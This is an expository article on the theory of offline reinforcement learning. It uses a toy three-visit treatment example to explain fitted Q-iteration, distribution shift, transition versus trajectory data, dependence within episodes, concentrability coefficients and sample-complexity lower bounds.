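# Independent Transitions and Policy-Generated Trajectories in Offline Reinforcement Learning

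## Learning a policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new situation. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total reward over the whole sequence. Usually the program gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, it must learn the rule only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes.

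The appeal of learning from recorded data is clearest where people are part of the environment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. Accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones is likely to do the most harm early on, when it has the least data. Hospitals already hold years of treatment records.

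### The decision process

Nearly all of the theory uses the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ at step $h$, a reward $r_h(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

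For example, a treatment plan with three visits has $H=3$. At each visit the patient's condition is good or poor, and the doctor either treats or waits. Every patient starts in poor condition. A visit in good condition earns 10 points, a visit in poor condition earns 0, and treating subtracts 3 points for side effects.

| Condition and action | Reward at this visit | Chance of good condition at the next visit |
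|---|---|---|
| Good, treat | 7 | 90% |
| Good, wait | 10 | 50% |
| Poor, treat | −3 | 50% |
| Poor, wait | 0 | 10% |

(Real medicine is messier, since symptoms and tests show only part of a patient's condition. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that a version of the model with hidden states may suit it better.)

A policy $\pi$ gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state and step. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in order; one step of it, together with the state that follows, is a transition. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Two value functions describe what a policy can expect to collect from some point on:

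$$V_h^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],\qquad Q_h^\pi(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big].$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state onward, and $Q$ is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation relates $Q$ at each step to $Q$ at the next, so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the best policy backwards from the last visit. At visit 3 treatment only loses points, so the doctor should wait, and the values are 10 in good condition and 0 in poor. At visit 2 treating a patient in good condition is worth $7+0.9\times 10=16$, against 15 for waiting; in poor condition treatment is worth 2 and waiting 1. At visit 1 treatment is worth $-3+0.5\times 16+0.5\times 2=6$, and waiting $0.1\times 16+0.9\times 2=3.4$. The best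 plan is therefore to treat at the first two visits and wait at the third, which is worth 6 points. The best attainable values are usually written $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

The occupancy measure is the probability that a policy visits each state-action pair at step $t$: $w_t^\pi(s,a)=\Pr_\pi[s_t=s,\,a_t=a]$. Under the best plan, 50% of patients are in good condition at visit 2 and 70% at visit 3. If the doctor always waits, the shares are 10% and 14%. A policy's value is the sum of its occupancy times the rewards, so two policies can differ in value only if their occupancies differ.

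Many papers use processes with no fixed end. They weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma<1$ is a discount factor. The occupancy measure becomes $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr_\pi[s_t=s,a_t=a]$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the effective horizon.

### Where the data come from

In practice the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate them, or the values that depend on them, from samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) organises the field by how those samples arise. An online learner acts in the environment and decides as it goes what to try next. A learner with a generative model, or simulator, can pick any state-action pair and receive a next state drawn from the true probabilities, independently at each query. An offline learner has only the data recorded under one or more earlier policies.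 The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy. In hospital records, for example, it is the way the doctors chose treatments.

The difference matters when the recorded data have gaps. Suppose the hospital's doctors almost never left a patient in poor condition untreated at the second visit. An online learner could try it, and a learner with a simulator could ask for a thousand such cases, but the offline learner can do neither. A larger log doesn't help much if the doctors' habits stay the same. A generative model is often unrealistic, but Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defend studying it as a benchmark because it removes the problem of gathering data and leaves only the problem of learning from them.

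The standard measure is sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm succeeds with a given number of samples on every problem in a class. A lower bound shows that every algorithm fails on at least one problem in the class if it has fewer than a given number of samples, so it can establish that a kind of data is inadequate, not just a particular method.

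Offline data are used for two tasks. Policy evaluation estimates the value of a given policy, called the target policy, and policy optimization searches for a good policy. In ordinary supervised learning, evaluation is easy. We can check an image classifier by counting its mistakes on images held back from training. Jiang and Xie stress that a policy can't be tested this way, because the held-back records show what followed the doctors' decisions, not what would have followed the new policy's. Even a finished policy's value therefore has to be estimated.

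### One pass of fitted Q-iteration

The prototype of many offline methods is fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, turned into a general recipe for use with any regression method. It starts from an estimate $\hat Q$ that is zero everywhere. In each round it gives every recorded transition a target, the recorded reward plus the best value that the current estimate assigns to the next state:

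$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a').$$

It then fits a new $\hat Q$ to these targets by regression and repeats. Their version handles a discounted process that never ends. With three visits and no discounting, one backward pass of three rounds is enough, and each round fits a separate estimate for one visit.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 patients. At visit 1, the doctors treated half of them. At visit 2, about 700 were in poor condition, and the doctors treated all but one of these. That patient recovered, which had a one in ten chance of happening without treatment. Suppose also that every other average in the record equals its true value, so this lucky recovery is the only flaw in the data.

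The first round fits the values for visit 3, where the targets are the rewards, and the fit is exact. In the second round, a patient in good condition who received treatment at visit 2 has target $7+10=17$ if the good condition lasted and 7 if it did not. It lasted for nine in ten of these patients, so the average target is 16, which is the correct value. The one patient in poor condition whom the doctors left untreated has target $0+10=10$. With no other targets to average, the estimate for waiting in poor condition is 10, while the true value is 1. The third round then uses that estimate to compute its targets for visit 1.

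| Visit, condition, action | True $Q^*$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, good, treat | 16 | 16 |
| 2, good, wait | 15 | 15 |
| 2, poor, treat | 2 | 2 |
| 2, poor, wait | 1 | 10 |
| 1, poor, treat | 6 | 10 |
| 1, poor, wait | 3.4 | 10.6 |

Both estimates for visit 1 are now badly wrong, although each is based on 500 patients and the regression fitted its targets perfectly. More first-visit data would not help, because the targets are wrong. The order of the two actions is also reversed. The resulting policy waits at visit 1 and waits again if the patient is still in poor condition. Its estimated value is 10.6, but its true value is 2.5, and another policy could have achieved 6.

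An underestimate would have done no harm here. If the untreated patient had stayed ill, the estimate for waiting would have been 0, the maximum would have been 2, for treatment, and the values computed for earlier states would have been correct. The maximum therefore passes on overestimates and mostly discards underestimates. The chance of a harmful error in this example is one in ten, but a problem with thousands of rarely recorded state-action pairs will have some that are overestimated by chance.

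Evaluating a fixed policy is less vulnerable to errors in the data than optimization is. Evaluation replaces the maximum with the action that the policy would take. For the plan "treat, treat, wait", the same flawed record gives the correct value of 6, since the plan never uses the bad entry. For "always wait", it gives 10.5, while the true value is 2.4. The accuracy of an evaluation depends on the data along the target policy's path, whereas optimization compares all policies and can be misled by errors along any of their paths.

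The result of this pass did not depend on which records belonged to the same patient, so shuffling the transitions within each visit would not change it. Ernst and colleagues make no assumption about the origin of the transitions, which could come from one long episode or from many independent short ones.

### Too many states for a table

The example keeps one number for each visit, state and action, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. For a learner with a generative model, Jamieson, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Washington lecture, puts the sample complexity at about $|S||A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ when each reward lies between 0 and 1. If a patient is described by thirty yes-or-no measurements, there are about a billion states. With two actions, three visits and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives nearly six trillion samples, ignoring constant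 factors. Most of the states would never occur in any hospital's records.

Function approximation replaces the table with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, such as linear formulas or neural networks, so that records of one state affect the estimates for others. In the treatment example, suppose the learner assumes that the value at each visit is a constant plus a fixed amount for good condition and a fixed amount for treatment. The true second-visit values fit this pattern exactly, with good condition adding 14 and treatment adding 1. If the second-visit patients in good condition split evenly between the two actions, least squares on the same 1,000 records now estimates the value of waiting in poor condition at about 1.1 instead of 10. The other 999 records outweigh the lucky patient's, and the resulting policy is correct.

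That worked because the true value function was in $\mathcal F$, an assumption called realizability. Some papers assume only that $Q^*\in\mathcal F$, while others make the much stronger assumption that $Q^\pi\in\mathcal F$ for every policy $\pi$. When realizability fails, the fit is biased, and Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that more data reduce noise but not this bias. Realizability often isn't enough in reinforcement learning, even with plenty of data, though someone used to supervised learning may expect it to be. This is because the regression has to fit the targets of every round, not only the final answer. The condition that it can do so is called Bellman completeness.

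Errors also grow as they propagate back to the first step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) splits the error of fitted Q-iteration after $K$ rounds into three parts. The first is left over from the starting guess and shrinks like $\gamma^K$. The second comes from sampling and shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, with $N$ samples per round. The third is the misfit of the function class multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a multiplier of 400 at $\gamma=0.95$. These are bounds, and the error on a given problem may be far smaller. The quadratic growth is also partly due to the method. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) proves linear growth with the horizon for two algorithms that estimate the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, instead of iterating.

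### The learned policy goes elsewhere

The lucky patient was one in 1,000 in the record, but under the learner's chosen policy, 900 patients in 1,000 would reach the second visit in poor condition and go untreated. This mismatch is called distribution shift. The learned policy visits states and actions at different frequencies than those in the data, so an estimate that is accurate on average over the data can be inaccurate on average over the states and actions the policy visits.

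A new policy cannot improve on the old one without some shift. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a necessary difference in the states that the two policies visit. That is slightly too strong, since a policy that changes only the last action of an episode visits the same states as before. However, the two policies must differ in the state-action pairs they visit.

Jamieson's lecture makes the cost precise for the table-based case. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is best according to the estimated probabilities, and let $n_t(s,a)$ be the number of records of a pair at step $t$. With high probability,

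$$V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\sum_{t,s,a}w_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,b_t(s,a)+2\sum_{t,s,a}w_t^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\,b_t(s,a),$$

where $b_t(s,a)$ is a margin of error proportional to $H/\sqrt{n_t(s,a)}$. The first sum weighs the margins by the occupancy of the best policy $\pi^*$. It is small if the data cover what the best policy does, and it is hard to see how anyone could ask for less. The second sum uses the occupancy of the learned policy. In the treatment example the pair with a single record has weight 0 in the first sum and 0.9 in the second, and its margin is ten times that of a pair with a hundred records. Jiang and Xie arrive at the same two requirements with function approximation. The second is the awkward one, because the learned policy is itself a product of the data, and nobody can know in advance where it will lead.

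Long episodes make the shift worse, even for a learner that is given the optimal action for every state in its data and only has to imitate. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues. Suppose the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step on states like those in the data. One error can take it to an unfamiliar state, where that error rate is no longer guaranteed and it may keep erring until the episode ends. In an episode of $H$ steps, an error at any step can lead to up to $H$ more, so the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\varepsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes per episode. The bound drops to $H\varepsilon$, or 0.1 mistakes, if the learner can run its policy, collect the states it reaches and obtain the optimal actions for them, but an offline learner cannot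 collect those states.

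## Separate transitions and whole trajectories

Shuffling the transitions within each visit doesn't change the result of fitted Q-iteration. Another method might still benefit from knowing which transitions belong to the same patient, depending on how the data arose. Papers that contrast "transitions" with "trajectories" don't always draw the same distinction.

### Two ways of collecting data

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare two collection mechanisms. In SA-sampling, someone fixes a probability distribution $\mu$ over state-action pairs, and the dataset consists of $n$ independent draws:

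$$(s_i,a_i)\sim\mu,\qquad s_i'\sim P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

each with its reward $r_i$. Every draw starts afresh. The result is independent-transition data.

In policy-induced collection, someone fixes a behaviour policy $\pi_b$ and a list of episode lengths that add up to $n$. Each episode begins in a state from the environment's own starting distribution and then alternates between the policy and the environment:

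$$a_t\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

When a policy generates the trajectories, nobody chooses which states appear. In the treatment example, every patient starts in poor condition. If the doctors treat half of them at the first visit, $0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.1=30\%$ are in good condition at the second. If the treatment helped 80% of patients in poor condition instead of 50%, the same doctors would find 45% in good condition. Under SA-sampling with a quarter of the second-visit records on each of the four state-action pairs, the share would be 50% for either treatment. So the state frequencies in a policy's log carry information about the environment, unlike those under SA-sampling.

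Xiao and colleagues consider this the main statistical difference between the mechanisms, and they prove that it can make learning from policy-induced data require exponentially more samples. They also find it hard to imagine a realistic use of SA-sampling without a simulator. Independent sampling is nevertheless a common assumption in theoretical work, often for convenience. Chen and colleagues adopt it for most of their chapter on offline learning to simplify the exposition, and remark that the results can often be extended to a single long trajectory.

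### Frequencies and links

SA-sampling and a policy's log differ both in where the frequencies of states and actions come from and in whether the steps of an episode stay linked. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions that make it possible to change one of these differences without the other.

- *General data.* Each step $h$ has its own distribution $\mu_h$ over state-action pairs, which can be anything. One sample contains one transition for each step, and these transitions are independent of one another. The state in which the first transition ends therefore has nothing to do with the state in which the second begins.
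- *Admissible data.* The sampling is the same, but some behaviour policy must have exactly these frequencies as its occupancy measure: $\mu_h(s,a)=w_h^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ for every step, state and action.
- *Trajectory data.* One sample is a complete episode $(s_1,a_1,r_1,s_2,a_2,r_2,\dots)$ of the behaviour policy.

Admissibility restricts only the frequencies. Write $\mu_h(s)$ for the total weight of state $s$ at step $h$, and $\rho$ for the starting distribution. Then admissible frequencies must satisfy

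$$\mu_1(s)=\rho(s),\qquad \mu_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a).$$

The condition means that the mix of patient states at each visit must be the mix that the previous visit's states and treatments produce. It is also sufficient, since the policy $\pi_b(a\mid s)=\mu_h(s,a)/\mu_h(s)$ then generates the frequencies. Suppose half of the first-visit patients receive treatment and the second-visit records split evenly over the four state-action pairs. Each visit's frequencies are possible on their own, because treating everybody at the first visit would leave half of the patients in good condition at the second. But treating half would leave only 30% in good condition, so no policy could have produced both visits and the dataset is not admissible.

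Trajectory data add the links. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) defines a trajectory as one sample from the joint distribution of all steps under the behaviour policy. Admissible data are samples from the marginal distributions of the same process, one step at a time. The two questions give four combinations:

| | Links cut | Links kept |
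|---|---|---|
| Frequencies chosen freely | General data, including SA-sampling | Simulator runs that continue from chosen states |
| Frequencies of a behaviour policy | Admissible data | Trajectory data |

Anyone with trajectories can make admissible data by taking the first transition from one episode, the second from another, and so on. Each transition has the right distribution for its step, and the transitions are independent because they come from different episodes. This method needs $H$ episodes to produce one sample. The factor of $H$ doesn't affect whether a problem needs polynomially or exponentially many samples, but it matters for more precise sample counts.

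The reverse conversion is impossible in general. An admissible sample records the state a patient reached after a first visit, but its second visit comes from a different patient, so it doesn't record what happened next to the first. Jia and colleagues conclude that admissible data are at least as hard to learn from as trajectories.

### When the links matter

In a small environment with fully observed states, the lost links cost nothing once there are enough data. The Markov property makes the probability of a whole episode a product:

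$$\Pr(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)=\rho(s_1)\,\pi_b(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)\,\pi_b(a_{h+1}\mid s_{h+1}).$$

Each factor involves at most one transition, so separate transitions are enough to estimate all of them. For the environment, the plug-in method that Xiao and colleagues analyse estimates $P(s'\mid s,a)$ as the number of recorded transitions from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, divided by the number of times the pair $(s,a)$ occurs. With unlimited admissible data, the estimates are exact for every pair that the behaviour policy visits, and the learner could simulate new episodes indistinguishable from real ones. If a first-visit record ends in poor condition, any of the hundreds of second-visit records that begin in poor condition can serve as its continuation, because the next state depends only on the present condition and treatment.

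The argument holds only if the recorded state is the full state. Suppose the hospital's notes leave out a chronic illness that makes the treatment useless. If the treatment fails at a patient's first visit, the patient is more likely to have the illness, and so less likely to respond at the second. We could detect this pattern in records that link each patient's visits, but not in separate transitions, however many we had.

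Joining separate transitions into trajectories also requires states to recur. Jia and colleagues point out that in a large state space, with high probability, no state will appear more than once in the data, so there is no second record to continue from. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs an example in which this matters. Two states, $u$ and $v$, lead to different sets of intermediate states, and only one of these sets leads to a state $B$. The learner has to determine whether $u$ or $v$ leads to $B$. It can do this from trajectories by looking two steps ahead. If the data contains only separate transitions, the learner sees $u$ lead to one intermediate state and a different intermediate state lead to $B$. It can't tell whether those two intermediate states are in the same set if the function class doesn't distinguish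 the sets.

Some arithmetic shows how fast this becomes hopeless. Suppose thirty yes-or-no measurements describe an intermediate state and all $2^{30}$ combinations are equally likely. With $n$ records of the first step and $n$ of the second, the expected number of matches is $n^2/2^{30}$, so the learner needs about 33,000 records of each step before it can expect even one. With a hundred measurements it needs about $10^{15}$. A single episode through $u$ settles the question in either case. (This is the favourable case for trajectories. Jia and colleagues also construct problems in which whole episodes don't rescue the learner.)

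### Shuffled, pooled and truncated logs

Some real datasets, such as shuffled logs, don't fit the definitions neatly. Shuffling hides the links between transitions but doesn't make the transitions independent. If 300 of 1,000 first-visit records end in good condition, then exactly 300 second-visit records begin in good condition, whereas with independent draws the two numbers would agree only roughly. In a large state space, shuffling may not even hide the links. If almost every state in the log is unique, matching the end state of one transition to the start state of another restores the order. Shuffling therefore destroys the links mainly where states recur often, which is where the links were least useful. Removing them reliably requires keeping only one transition from each episode.

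Pooled logs are common too. A replay buffer, for instance, is a store of transitions that a learning program has gathered under a succession of policies. Suppose that one doctor treats every patient at every visit, another treats none, and each sees half of the patients. The second-visit records then look like this:

| Second visit | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Good condition | 25% | 5% |
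| Poor condition | 25% | 45% |

These frequencies are admissible because they are an average of attainable frequencies and the condition above is linear in $\mu$. The policy that attains them treats half of the patients at the first visit. At the second, it treats five in six of those in good condition and about 36% of those in poor condition. Neither doctor follows this policy, but we can't tell that from separate transitions.

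Whole episodes can distinguish the pooled log from data generated by the averaged policy. Under the averaged policy, about 20% of patients would receive treatment at the first visit but not at the second. The pooled log contains no such patient, so its episodes are not trajectory data from any policy that depends only on the current state. In a real replay buffer, the episodes are also not independent of one another, because the program learned each policy partly from earlier episodes.

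With a simulator that can start anywhere, the user can pick a state-action pair at random, run one step and start again, which is SA-sampling. The user can also run each simulation to the end of the episode. This keeps the links between successive transitions, and from the second step onward, how often each state appears depends on the environment's dynamics. Such runs may begin with patients in good condition at the first visit, which never happens in the treatment example. The transitions are therefore linked as in trajectory data, but their frequencies don't match those of any policy in the original process.

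The definitions differ on whether a log may stop after two steps. A 2022 lower bound by Foster and colleagues uses data drawn in equal parts from only the first two steps of a policy, $\mu=\tfrac12(w_1^{\pi_b}+w_2^{\pi_b})$. They called this admissible, but Jia and colleagues don't, because their definition requires the data to contain information about every step. The definition of policy-induced collection in Xiao and colleagues would allow the truncated episodes, since it permits episodes of any length. Foster and colleagues work with a discounted process in which the first two steps can already cover every pair that matters. But in a process with a fixed horizon and separate states for each step, a log that ends after two steps contains no information about the third. Whether the hard example depends on leaving out part of every episode therefore affects how convincing the lower bound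 is.

### Dependence within an episode

The steps of an episode depend on one another, so $n$ transitions from $n/H$ episodes are not $n$ independent observations. How much this matters depends on what the learner wants to estimate. Suppose each patient's state includes a blood group, which never changes, and the log holds one 100-step episode from each of 1,000 patients. The log then contains only 1,000 independent observations of blood group. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain rare group, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100,000 transitions involves it. If the transitions were independent, the chance would be about $e^{-100}$.

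The next state, however, is a fresh random draw at every step, given the present state and action. If a patient with the rare group appears, 100 steps of data on that patient contain 100 draws from the transition probabilities. Dependence mostly affects which states appear and how often.

It can also bias simple averages. Karabag and Topcu (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a process stays in its first state with some fixed probability at each step and otherwise leaves for good. The natural estimate of that probability is the share of recorded steps on which the process stayed. But every path contains exactly one departure, and if the process leaves on the first step, the estimate is zero, however likely staying was. If the true probability is 0.7, the estimate from a single path averages about 0.48. The largest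 bias for any value of the true probability is 0.22.

Using only the first transition from each state in each path removes the bias but discards most of the data. Karabag and Topcu keep all the data and use a concentration inequality that remains valid when the number of samples is random and depends on earlier outcomes. The number of samples it requires from a state-action pair is of the same order as with independent draws, up to logarithmic factors.

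If every state belongs to a single step, an episode can't return to a state, so this particular bias disappears, but a subtler dependence between steps remains. If unusually many patients recover after the first visit, the estimated recovery probability is too high, and the second-visit data also contain more patients in good condition. A method that works backwards combines its second-visit estimates with its first-visit ones, and the standard proofs assume the two are independent. Earlier analyses split the episodes into $H$ batches and used a different batch for each step. With 100 steps, each estimate uses 1% of the data.

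Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, need only two batches. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Split the episodes into a main half and an auxiliary half.
2. For each state $s$ and step $h$, count the transitions from $s$ in the auxiliary half, $N_h^{\text{aux}}(s)$. Reduce the count by a safety margin:
$$N_h^{\text{trim}}(s)=\max\Big\{N_h^{\text{aux}}(s)-10\sqrt{N_h^{\text{aux}}(s)\log(HS/\delta)},\,0\Big\},$$
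where $S$ is the number of states and $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of failure.
3. Pick that many transitions from $s$ at step $h$ at random from the main half, and learn from these alone.

To see why this works, suppose every state and step has a pile of cards, each showing an action and a next state drawn in advance. At each step, an episode turns over one card from the pile for its current state. The cards in different piles are independent, but the cards at one step determine how many cards the episodes turn over from each pile at the next. Since these counts are the only connection between the piles, the procedure uses other patients, those in the auxiliary half, to set the number of cards to keep. The safety margin ensures that the main half almost always has enough cards. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-8\delta$, the trimmed dataset coincides with one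 whose transitions are independent given the counts.

The constants are too large for small datasets. With two conditions, three visits and $\delta=0.01$, a state needs about 640 auxiliary records before the procedure keeps any of its transitions. The record of 1,000 patients has at most 500 in the auxiliary half, so the procedure would discard everything. With a million patients, it would keep about 96% of the main half's records of poor condition at the second visit. Constants aside, the procedure is good enough for an algorithm whose sample complexity is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and Li and colleagues attribute much of this to avoiding the $H$ batches. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses the same procedure to estimate transition probabilities from exploratory episodes.

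None of this helps with one long trajectory that never restarts, because it has no independent episodes to split. Analyses of that case usually assume mixing, meaning that the present state's influence on the state $k$ steps later fades, typically like $e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c>0$. Widely separated parts of the trajectory are then nearly independent. This is a strong assumption, and it fails completely in the blood-group example, where one patient's record contains no information about other blood groups, however long it runs.

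In 2008, Antos, Szepesvári and Munos analyzed learning from a single sample path. A later paper in this line of work, *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026), applies mixing to deep Q-networks, a method that repeatedly fits a neural network to small samples from a replay buffer. Earlier theory of this method had treated those samples as independent. In the paper's experiments on three standard test environments, sampling from the buffer weakened the dependence between samples but did not remove it.

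Halgryn and colleagues' error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the function to be learned and $d$ its effective number of dimensions. The corresponding bound for independent data shrinks like $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. With $s=2$ and $d=4$, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. Both rates are upper bounds, so this comparison doesn't establish how much more data dependent samples actually require. In the proof, mixing reduces the effective sample size only from $n$ to about $n/\log n$. The rest of the gap arises because the complexity of the network class enters the bound squared, and a sharper argument might avoid that. The analysis also assumes that one fixed policy filled the buffer, leaving open the case of a policy that changes as it learns.

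## Which states and actions each kind of data contains

In the treatment example, fitted Q-iteration went wrong because the doctors treated all but one of the about 700 patients who were in poor condition at the second visit. Linking each patient's visits would not have helped, since the data would still have contained only one untreated patient in that condition. In the theory, the concentrability coefficient measures such gaps by comparing how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the data contain it.

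### Measuring coverage

Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the share of the data for step $h$ that falls on the pair $(s,a)$, and let $w_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$. The policy's concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^\pi=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{w_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},$$

where $0/0$ counts as 0. If the policy visits a pair that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite. It can't be less than 1, because the shares and the occupancies both add up to 1 at every step, and it equals 1 only if the two agree everywhere. When the best policy's coefficient is close to 1, Chen and colleagues speak of near-expert data, since it may then be enough to imitate the recorded decisions.

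Single-policy coverage means the coefficient is bounded for one policy, usually the best one, whose coefficient is written $C^*$. All-policy coverage means one bound holds for every policy.

The treatment example has only two states, so both are easy to compute. Suppose the doctors treat patients as in the earlier record, and treat half of everyone at the third visit. The second visit then looks like this:

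| Second visit | Share of data | Share under the best plan | Ratio | Largest share under any policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, treat | 15% | 50% | 3.3 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Good, wait | 15% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Poor, treat | 69.9% | 50% | 0.7 | 90% | 1.3 |
| Poor, wait | 0.1% | 0% | 0 | 90% | 900 |

No ratio at the other two visits exceeds 4, so the best plan has a coefficient of 3.3. The all-policy coefficient is 900 because a policy that waits at both visits relies on a state-action pair that makes up a thousandth of the data. If the doctors had treated every patient in poor condition, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite, but the best plan's would still be 3.3.

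Most older guarantees assume all-policy coverage. For fitted Q-iteration with independent transitions and Bellman completeness, Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sample of order

$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

is enough. Here $C$ is the all-policy coefficient, a notion that they trace to a 2003 paper by Munos, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and $\varepsilon$ is the error as a fraction of the largest possible return. The requirement grows in proportion to $C$, so a coefficient of 900 instead of 3.3 means about 270 times as much data.

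### A combination lock

With SA-sampling, all-policy coverage is easy to achieve in a small environment. If the data is divided equally among all pairs of $S$ states and $A$ actions, no policy's coefficient can exceed $SA$, whatever the environment's dynamics, because no occupancy can exceed 1. Collecting data with a behaviour policy does not guarantee this bound.

A combination lock has ten positions, with four actions available at each. The right action moves the lock to the next position or, at the tenth, opens it. Any of the other three prevents further progress in that episode. The learner can see the current position but doesn't know in advance which actions are right.

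A behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly at random opens the lock in one episode out of $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$. In a million episodes, it reaches the fifth position about 3,900 times and the tenth about four times, and the lock has a 39% chance of never opening. The best policy reaches the tenth position and takes the right action there in every episode, so $C^*$ is also $4^{10}$.

Now suppose instead that each transition starts from one of the 40 relevant pairs, drawn independently and uniformly. When $k$ pairs are still missing, the next draw finds a new one with probability $k/40$, so the average number of draws needed to see all of them is

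$$40\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{40}\right)\approx 171.$$

The learner can then find the right action at each of the ten positions and combine these actions, even though no two of its transitions come from the same episode. The best policy divides its steps equally among ten of the 40 pairs, so $C^*=4$.

Cutting the random policy's episodes into separate transitions gives admissible data with the same number of visits to the tenth position, about four per million episodes. The whole gap therefore comes from which states the data contain, not from whether the steps stay linked.

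An online learner can also open this lock easily, by the 31st episode at the latest, because each failed episode rules out one action at one position and there are only 30 wrong actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums up the offline learner's disadvantage by describing its coverage as "inherited, not constructed".

The limit of $SA$ is useful only while the number of states is small. Suppose that every sequence of ten actions led to a different final state. There would be $4^{10}$ final states, and some policy would reach each of them with certainty. Since the shares of the data add up to 1, at least one final state would have a share of $1/4^{10}$ or less, and the all-policy coefficient would be at least $4^{10}$ for any data at all. Chen and Jiang prove the general result: without restrictions on the dynamics, even the most favourable data distribution doesn't allow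 learning from a polynomial number of samples. (Free choice of the distribution also permits over-coverage, where data include states that no policy reaches.)

### The best policy chosen in advance

A behaviour policy designed for a particular lock can open it more often than the random policy does. Xiao and colleagues ask what someone can achieve if they must choose the policy before knowing anything about the dynamics.

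The order of the choices is important. First, someone who knows the numbers of states and actions and the starting distribution picks a behaviour policy. The policy and the learning algorithm then have to work in every environment of that size. Earlier lower bounds let an adversary pick the behaviour policy as well as the environment, so they left open whether a better policy would have solved the problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with horizon $H$ and $\varepsilon<1/2$, even the best choice requires at least on the order of

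$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes.

In every state, the chosen policy must give at least one of the $A$ actions a probability of $1/A$ or less. The proof builds a lock in which that action is always the correct one, so an episode opens a lock of $H$ positions with probability at most $A^{-H}$.

Behind the lock is a noisy reward, whose average is $2\varepsilon$ in one version of the environment and $-2\varepsilon$ in the other. The versions are otherwise identical. A good policy opens the lock in the first version and leaves it closed in the second, and only the episodes that open it provide any evidence about which version is real. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, the relative entropy between the two possible datasets, a measure of how well the data distinguish them, is at most $8m\varepsilon^2/A^H$ after $m$ episodes. It follows that in one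 of the versions the algorithm fails with probability at least

$$\tfrac14\exp\!\left(-\frac{8m\varepsilon^2}{A^H}\right).$$

For the ten-position lock with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, $m$ has to be about 21 million. The log then contains about 20 openings, roughly the number needed to tell the two noisy rewards apart.

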